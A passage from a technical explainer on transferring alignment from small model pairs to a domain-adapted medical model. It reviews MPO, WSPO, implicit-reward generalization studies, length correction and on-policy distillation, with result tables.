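| Gemma-2-9B-it, harmful requests | 0% | 14% | 24% | 26% |

Llama hardly distinguished safe from unsafe responses in Bengali and Swahili. Noisy machine translation may have reduced the difference, but the model also behaved much less safely in those languages. Llama-3.1-8B rarely slips into English, so a model pair can be free of language confusion and still contribute little in a language such as Bengali.

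MPO trains the model to widen these gaps until they match its own gap in English. Its main loss is the squared difference between the two, and a second term keeps the model's internal representation of English prompts close to the original. Training used only 700 preference pairs, 100 for each of seven languages. On MultiJail, a multilingual test of harmful requests, MPO cut the average attack success rate against Llama from 31.9% to 6.0%, and the rate in Swahili from 37.8% to 10.8%. Ordinary preference training on the same data cut the average to 14.7%. After MPO, multilingual knowledge scores fell slightly, from 45.4% to 44.7%, and multilingual math scores rose from 40.1% to 44.7%.

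Zhao and colleagues could use the English gap as a standard because, as in Yang's experiment, the standard came from the model being trained. A 7B pair's gap has no such natural match in a drifted 70B target, and copying it directly might weaken preferences the target already has. The measurement is easier to reuse. With 100 pairs of good and bad answers in Tamil, the hospital could compute the small pair's implicit reward for each answer and check how often the good one scores higher before letting the small pair influence the target.

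## Whether the small model's reward can be trusted on unfamiliar text

The hospital could also use the small Llama 2 pair only as a judge and train Meditron-70B on its implicit reward. Any mistake in the reward could then end up in Meditron-70B's weights.

One way to train on the reward is to rank the target's own responses and teach it to prefer the best, as Yang and colleagues did across languages, using one model as both the source of the reward and the target. But this requires some of the responses to be good. If Meditron-70B answers a question with ten abstracts, the top-ranked response will still be an abstract. The other way is to take existing responses, such as those in a public chat dataset, and train the target until its probability for each one has changed in line with the small model's. This should be easier for a raw base model, since it doesn't have to produce a good response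 first.

### Fitting the target to the small pair

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, fit the target to existing responses. Write $\pi_T$ for the target before training and $\pi_\theta$ for the same model during training. Their method, WSPO, minimizes

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_T(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_A(y\mid x)}{\pi_B(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right].
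$$

The first log-ratio measures how far training has moved the target model on response $y$, and the second measures how far tuning moved the small model. The loss is zero when the target's log-ratio is $1/\gamma$ times the small model's, so $\gamma$ is the inverse of the shift strength. Because the loss compares whole responses, it avoids proxy-tuning's token-by-token approximation.

It also leaves out the constant $Z$ that makes the best model's probabilities sum to one. Zhu and colleagues argue that $Z$ will be close to 1, which is doubtful for a large shift at high strength. In the made-up drug question, tuning made "Yes" eight times more likely in the small model. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the loss would be zero only if the medical target made "Yes" $8^{10}$ times more likely. But a token that starts at 5% can become at most 20 times more likely, so training would push "Yes" towards certainty.

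The main experiments transferred a smaller change, only the preference stage, because the "before" models, small and large, could already follow instructions. Zhu and colleagues gave the small model preference training on UltraFeedback, a general set of prompts with ranked responses, then trained the target on the preferred responses with $\gamma = 0.1$. The table shows win rates against an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

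| Small pair and target | Small model, before and after | Target before | Target, direct preference training | Target, WSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B and 7B, tuned by the researchers | 0.9, 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B and 7B, official instruct models | 2.4, 4.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, instruct models | 12.6, 11.2 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 57.2 |

In every row, the small pair's reward helped the target more than direct training on the preference data did. The Llama result is odd because preference training had slightly lowered the small model's own score. Zhu and colleagues say they can't explain why the effect grows in the larger model. The strength of the shift is part of the explanation. Setting $\gamma = 0.1$ corresponds to a shift strength of 10, far above anything that worked in decoding. When they used the 7B model's own before-and-after pair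 as the reward, with a different judge, the score was 10.9 at $\gamma = 1$ and 15.3 at $\gamma = 0.1$. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because the 1.5B pair reached 27.7 with that judge.

Longer answers may also explain some of the gain. On AlpacaEval 2, the official 7B model's raw win rate rose by 20.0 points, but its length-corrected rate rose by only 16.3.

The target lost little of its knowledge. The official 7B model scored 69.9 on the MMLU exam before WSPO and 69.4 after, and its GSM8K score stayed at about 78. It remained well above the small model, which scored 55.7 on MMLU and 59.8 on GSM8K. However, none of these targets had gone through continued pretraining on a specialty.

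In another test, closer to the hospital's case, Zhu and colleagues used the full difference between Qwen2-1.5B and its instruct version to train the raw Qwen2-7B base model. The Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.7 to 9.3. They attribute the small gain to the lack of a supervised stage, which would have supplied good example answers. The training signal also carries little information, since each response gives the target a single number to match, whereas proxy-tuning corrects every possible next token at every step. Transfer to a raw base model did work on a much simpler task, in which a 7B base model learned from a 1.5B pair to keep its summaries within a set length about as reliably as a model trained directly to do so.

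### Training compared with decoding

With WSPO, a team chooses the text on which it measures the shift. If the team trains only on general chat prompts, the pair of small models never has to score a drug name or a dose, unlike in proxy-tuning, so the pair's medical mistakes cannot pass directly to the target model.

Training may also reduce the interaction error that drift causes in decoding. A 70B model that learns to answer questions can combine that behavior with its medical knowledge in its own layers, much as it can when a team adds the alignment shift to its weights.

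However, the WSPO loss anchors the model to the drifted model $\pi_T$ only on the responses in the training set. If that set is all general chat, the loss doesn't penalize changes in the probability of a medical fact, which updates to shared weights can still cause. A team could add medical passages to the training data and set the small pair's log-ratio to zero on them, so that any change in their probability relative to $\pi_T$ would raise the loss. Zhu and colleagues didn't try this.

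A shift applied during decoding is still easier to undo than one trained into the model, which requires another training run or a return to the saved weights. Training also takes more compute. Zhu and colleagues used eight H100 processors for target models of only 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Whether general preferences reach the specialty

Training on general prompts preserves the target model's medical knowledge only because it doesn't involve medicine, and for the same reason it might not change how the model answers medical questions. The hospital needs preferences learned on everyday requests to carry over to clinical ones.

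Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this kind of transfer in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B base models on human preferences from one domain and tested the models in another. The largest shift was from summarizing informal Reddit posts to summarizing news articles. The table gives the share of the models' news summaries that GPT-5-nano preferred to the human reference. The rows differ in the text used for supervised tuning, but the preferences always came from Reddit.

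| Supervised tuning on | Llama, no preferences | Llama, Reddit preferences | OLMo, no preferences | OLMo, Reddit preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 36.1 | 38.3 | 39.0 | 40.1 |
| Reddit and news | 57.3 | 68.5 | 40.4 | 66.9 |
| News | 54.9 | 56.8 | 38.2 | 60.4 |

(These figures are for direct preference optimization, one of five preference methods in the comparison.)

When the supervised stage covered only Reddit, the preferences added one or two points on news, even though the Llama model won 85% of comparisons on Reddit. When the supervised stage included news, the same preferences added between 2 and 27 points. The preferences can evidently carry over to a new domain, but mostly when the model has already been trained on example answers from that domain. Meditron-70B was trained on a great deal of medical text but few answers to doctors' questions, so a small set of medical example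 answers might improve the transfer more than a better reward would.

Smaller domain changes caused less trouble. After training on engineering questions, Llama won 64.0% of comparisons on engineering and 62.0% on cooking. But the untuned model already won 61.4% on cooking, so there was little room to improve.

Karouzos and colleagues got much better news summaries by having a larger model write examples for the smaller one to learn from. Supervised tuning on these examples alone brought Llama's win rate to 83.4%, the highest in the comparison. When the models were also trained to prefer the examples to the original summaries, Llama reached 78.5% and OLMo 72.3%. Learning from the larger model also made the output much less varied. The teacher in that study was larger than the student, whereas a 7B chat model writing the preferred medical answers for Meditron-70B would have less medical knowledge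 than the model it was teaching.

### How well the reward ranks unfamiliar answers

If general prompts aren't enough, the team has to score medical responses, and the outcome depends on how good the reward is on unfamiliar text. An implicit reward is usually compared with an explicit reward model, which is a language model with an added output layer that scores each response. Both can learn from the same preference data.

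Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets and tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The score is the share of pairs in which the reward ranks the preferred response higher, so random guessing gives 50%.

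| Test data, average over models and training sets | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| Five other datasets | 63.5 | 66.3 |

The implicit and explicit reward models were equally accurate on familiar data, but the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons on unfamiliar data, by about 3 points on average and 7 at most. For the hospital, the drop in both models' accuracy is more worrying than the gap between them. An implicit reward that was 27 points better than chance on familiar data was only 13 or 14 points better on unfamiliar data, and all the data consisted of English chat, web answers and summaries. Some of the drop may reflect noisier labels in the unfamiliar datasets.

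A small difference in accuracy can matter a lot once a model trains on the scores. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to rank Gemma-2B's own responses over two further rounds of preference training. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap between implicit and explicit reward models to the implicit reward's dependence on particular words. In the simplest case, responses are one token long and the network's hidden states are fixed. Each training step then raises the logit of the preferred token, lowers that of the rejected one, and leaves the others unchanged. Two tokens that never appeared in training therefore keep equal rewards, and the model can only guess between them. An explicit reward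 model scores the hidden state after the response. Because that state reflects meaning, the model can generalize to words it never saw in training.

In an experiment with longer responses and full training, Razin and colleagues taught four small models to prefer agreement ("In my view, the answer is yes") to disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly". The explicit reward ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning, because the two compete for probability. The experiment used only a handful of handwritten responses, so it exaggerates what would happen after ordinary chat tuning, but the same mechanism should operate there.

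This weakness is partly an advantage in decoding. If neither of two drug names appeared in the small model's preference data, tuning should shift both by similar amounts, so proxy-tuning would leave the target model's odds between them about the same. But a reward that scores both drugs about equally is much less useful for judging answers that differ in which drug they name.

On realistic data the results were mixed. The researchers trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either general chat or mathematics.

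| Trained on | Tested on | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| Chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 60.2 | 66.5 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51.7 | 50.5 |

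The third row is the most encouraging result here for a general pair, since an implicit reward learned from chat ranked mathematics and code answers better than the explicit one did. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work, but it may be partly that they trained on only 2,000 chat examples. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on much more of the same dataset and tested it on a similar set of reasoning problems, the implicit reward scored 71.7% and the explicit one 83.0%. The implicit reward's accuracy was about the same in both studies. It seems reasonable to expect roughly 70% on technical subjects that small models handle fairly well, and less on medical topics that Llama-2-7B handles very poorly.

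All these implicit rewards came from preference training alone. A reward computed from Llama-2-7B-chat and its raw base also reflects supervised fine-tuning, so it should be better at distinguishing responses that have the form of an answer from those that don't. These studies didn't test how it ranks two well-formed answers.

### Tone, length and accumulated error

Suppose Meditron-70B writes two answers to a dosing question, one with the right dose in the dry style of a journal and one with the wrong dose in a warm, well-organized reply. If the general pair doesn't distinguish the right dose from the wrong one, its rewards for the two doses are about equal, and the friendlier answer ranks higher because of its tone. Equal rewards for the doses would be harmless in proxy-tuning, but in ranking they let the rest of the response determine which dose is chosen.

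The harm depends on the target's responses. If their tone is unrelated to their accuracy, the right dose appears as often in rejected answers as in preferred ones, and the target learns nothing about doses from training. But if the medical model is most accurate when it writes like a journal, the reward will regularly be higher for its less accurate answers.

A model can sometimes recognize correct answers that it cannot generate. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, although the model never produced a valid route. But it had learned from 1,000 labeled examples of that task, whereas a chat model's preference data is unlikely to contain many pairs that differ only in a clinical detail.

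Small errors also add up over a long answer. Suppose the pair's log-ratio is wrong at each token by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the errors are independent. Their variances add, so over 400 tokens the standard deviation of the total is

$$
0.1\times\sqrt{400} = 2.
$$

The error in the score difference between two such answers has a standard deviation of about 2.8. If the better answer should score 2 points higher, the reward will rank the two in the wrong order about 24% of the time. Dividing the scores by length doesn't help, because it shrinks the lead and the error together. This calculation assumes independent errors, which is the favorable case. A consistent error of 0.01 per token adds up to 4 over the same answer.

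Noise in the reward is most harmful for facts that depend on a single word. A preference for the correct drug might add 1 to the log-ratio, which is half the standard deviation of the noise from the rest of the answer. When two responses are identical except for the drug's name, most of that noise cancels. Such pairs are a good way to test whether a reward favors correct medical facts, but a model's own samples rarely differ in only one word.

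A consistent error per token also biases the reward toward long or short answers. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had preference-trained 7B and 8B models rank their own responses, and the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Their method, DICE, subtracts a length penalty, as Yang and colleagues did, and searches for the penalty that brings the average length difference closest to zero. A penalty of 0.023 per character brought the difference to −21 characters.

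DICE also mixes in some of the original human preference data, because training on the implicit reward alone could make the model lose knowledge it already had. With both corrections, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 8.0 points for one model and 9.4 for the other. Both were general models that scored their own responses, so the reward never came from a model with less knowledge than the one being trained.

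The hospital could copy the length correction, but it would have to fit the penalty to Meditron-70B's own responses. It should then check whether the penalty removes padding or necessary warnings, since both add length. Chen and colleagues could correct for length because a computer can count it, but we have no equally simple way to count how much of a score comes from tone.

### An earlier version of the target as the teacher

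None of these reward experiments used a continually pretrained target. The closest test of restoring alignment by training after domain adaptation is in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), though its teacher was not a small model. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions, further on those documents. The model learned a good deal about the company but became worse at following instructions.

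To repair the damage, the company used the model from before the document training as a teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) also describes this. The drifted model, the student, writes a response, and the teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token. The average penalty is the per-token KL divergence from the student to the teacher.

The student learns to recover from its own mistakes because it writes the text, and it is graded on every token instead of once per response. The results below are Thinking Machines' own, as listed in Yiran's notes on the post.

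| Model | Questions about company documents | Instructions followed (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, with chat data mixed in | 36% | 79% |
| The same, after distillation from the original Qwen3-8B | 41% | 83% |

The final model followed instructions nearly as well as the original and kept most of the new knowledge. Although the teacher had never seen the documents, the model answered more questions about them after distillation than before, perhaps because it had become better at using what it knew. These results are direct evidence that training can restore alignment after drift without erasing domain knowledge.

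Distillation did less than the first and last rows suggest. Mixing chat data into the document training had already raised instruction following from 45% to 79%, and distillation added the last four points. The listed results don't include distillation on the model trained on documents alone, which had drifted further. Meditron-70B would be an even harder case, because it never learned to follow instructions. Thinking Machines points out that this kind of training strengthens responses the student can already produce, so a model that seldom begins an answer would give the teacher few answers to grade. A hospital would probably need to train the model on some supervised examples first.

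A small general model can't serve as the teacher directly. The penalty is lowest when the student's predictions match the teacher's exactly, so a 7B chat teacher would train Meditron-70B to imitate a 7B model. The hospital would instead have to use the proxy-tuned combination $p_T\,(p_A/p_B)^{\alpha}$ as the teacher, which applies the difference between the small models. Meditron-70B would then learn to reproduce proxy-tuning without running the small models, and the team could limit this training to general prompts. Any mistakes in the shift on those prompts would still be trained into the model's weights.

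An earlier version of a model may teach it better than a stronger model from the same family. When Thinking Machines generated the chat data for the mix, responses from Qwen3-8B preserved the 8B model's chat skills better than responses from the larger Qwen3-32B did. If a close match between teacher and student matters that much within one family, a 7B pair starts at a disadvantage with a drifted 70B target. The closest equivalent to an earlier aligned version of Meditron-70B is Llama-2-70B-chat, which is the same size and comes from the same base model.

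A team without such a model might be able to use the target model itself. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model on its own responses when only example answers are available. They rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. At the hospital, Meditron-70B with solved examples in its prompt would teach the same model to answer without them. The teacher would know as much medicine as the student, and the hospital would need only enough good examples to show the teacher how to answer.
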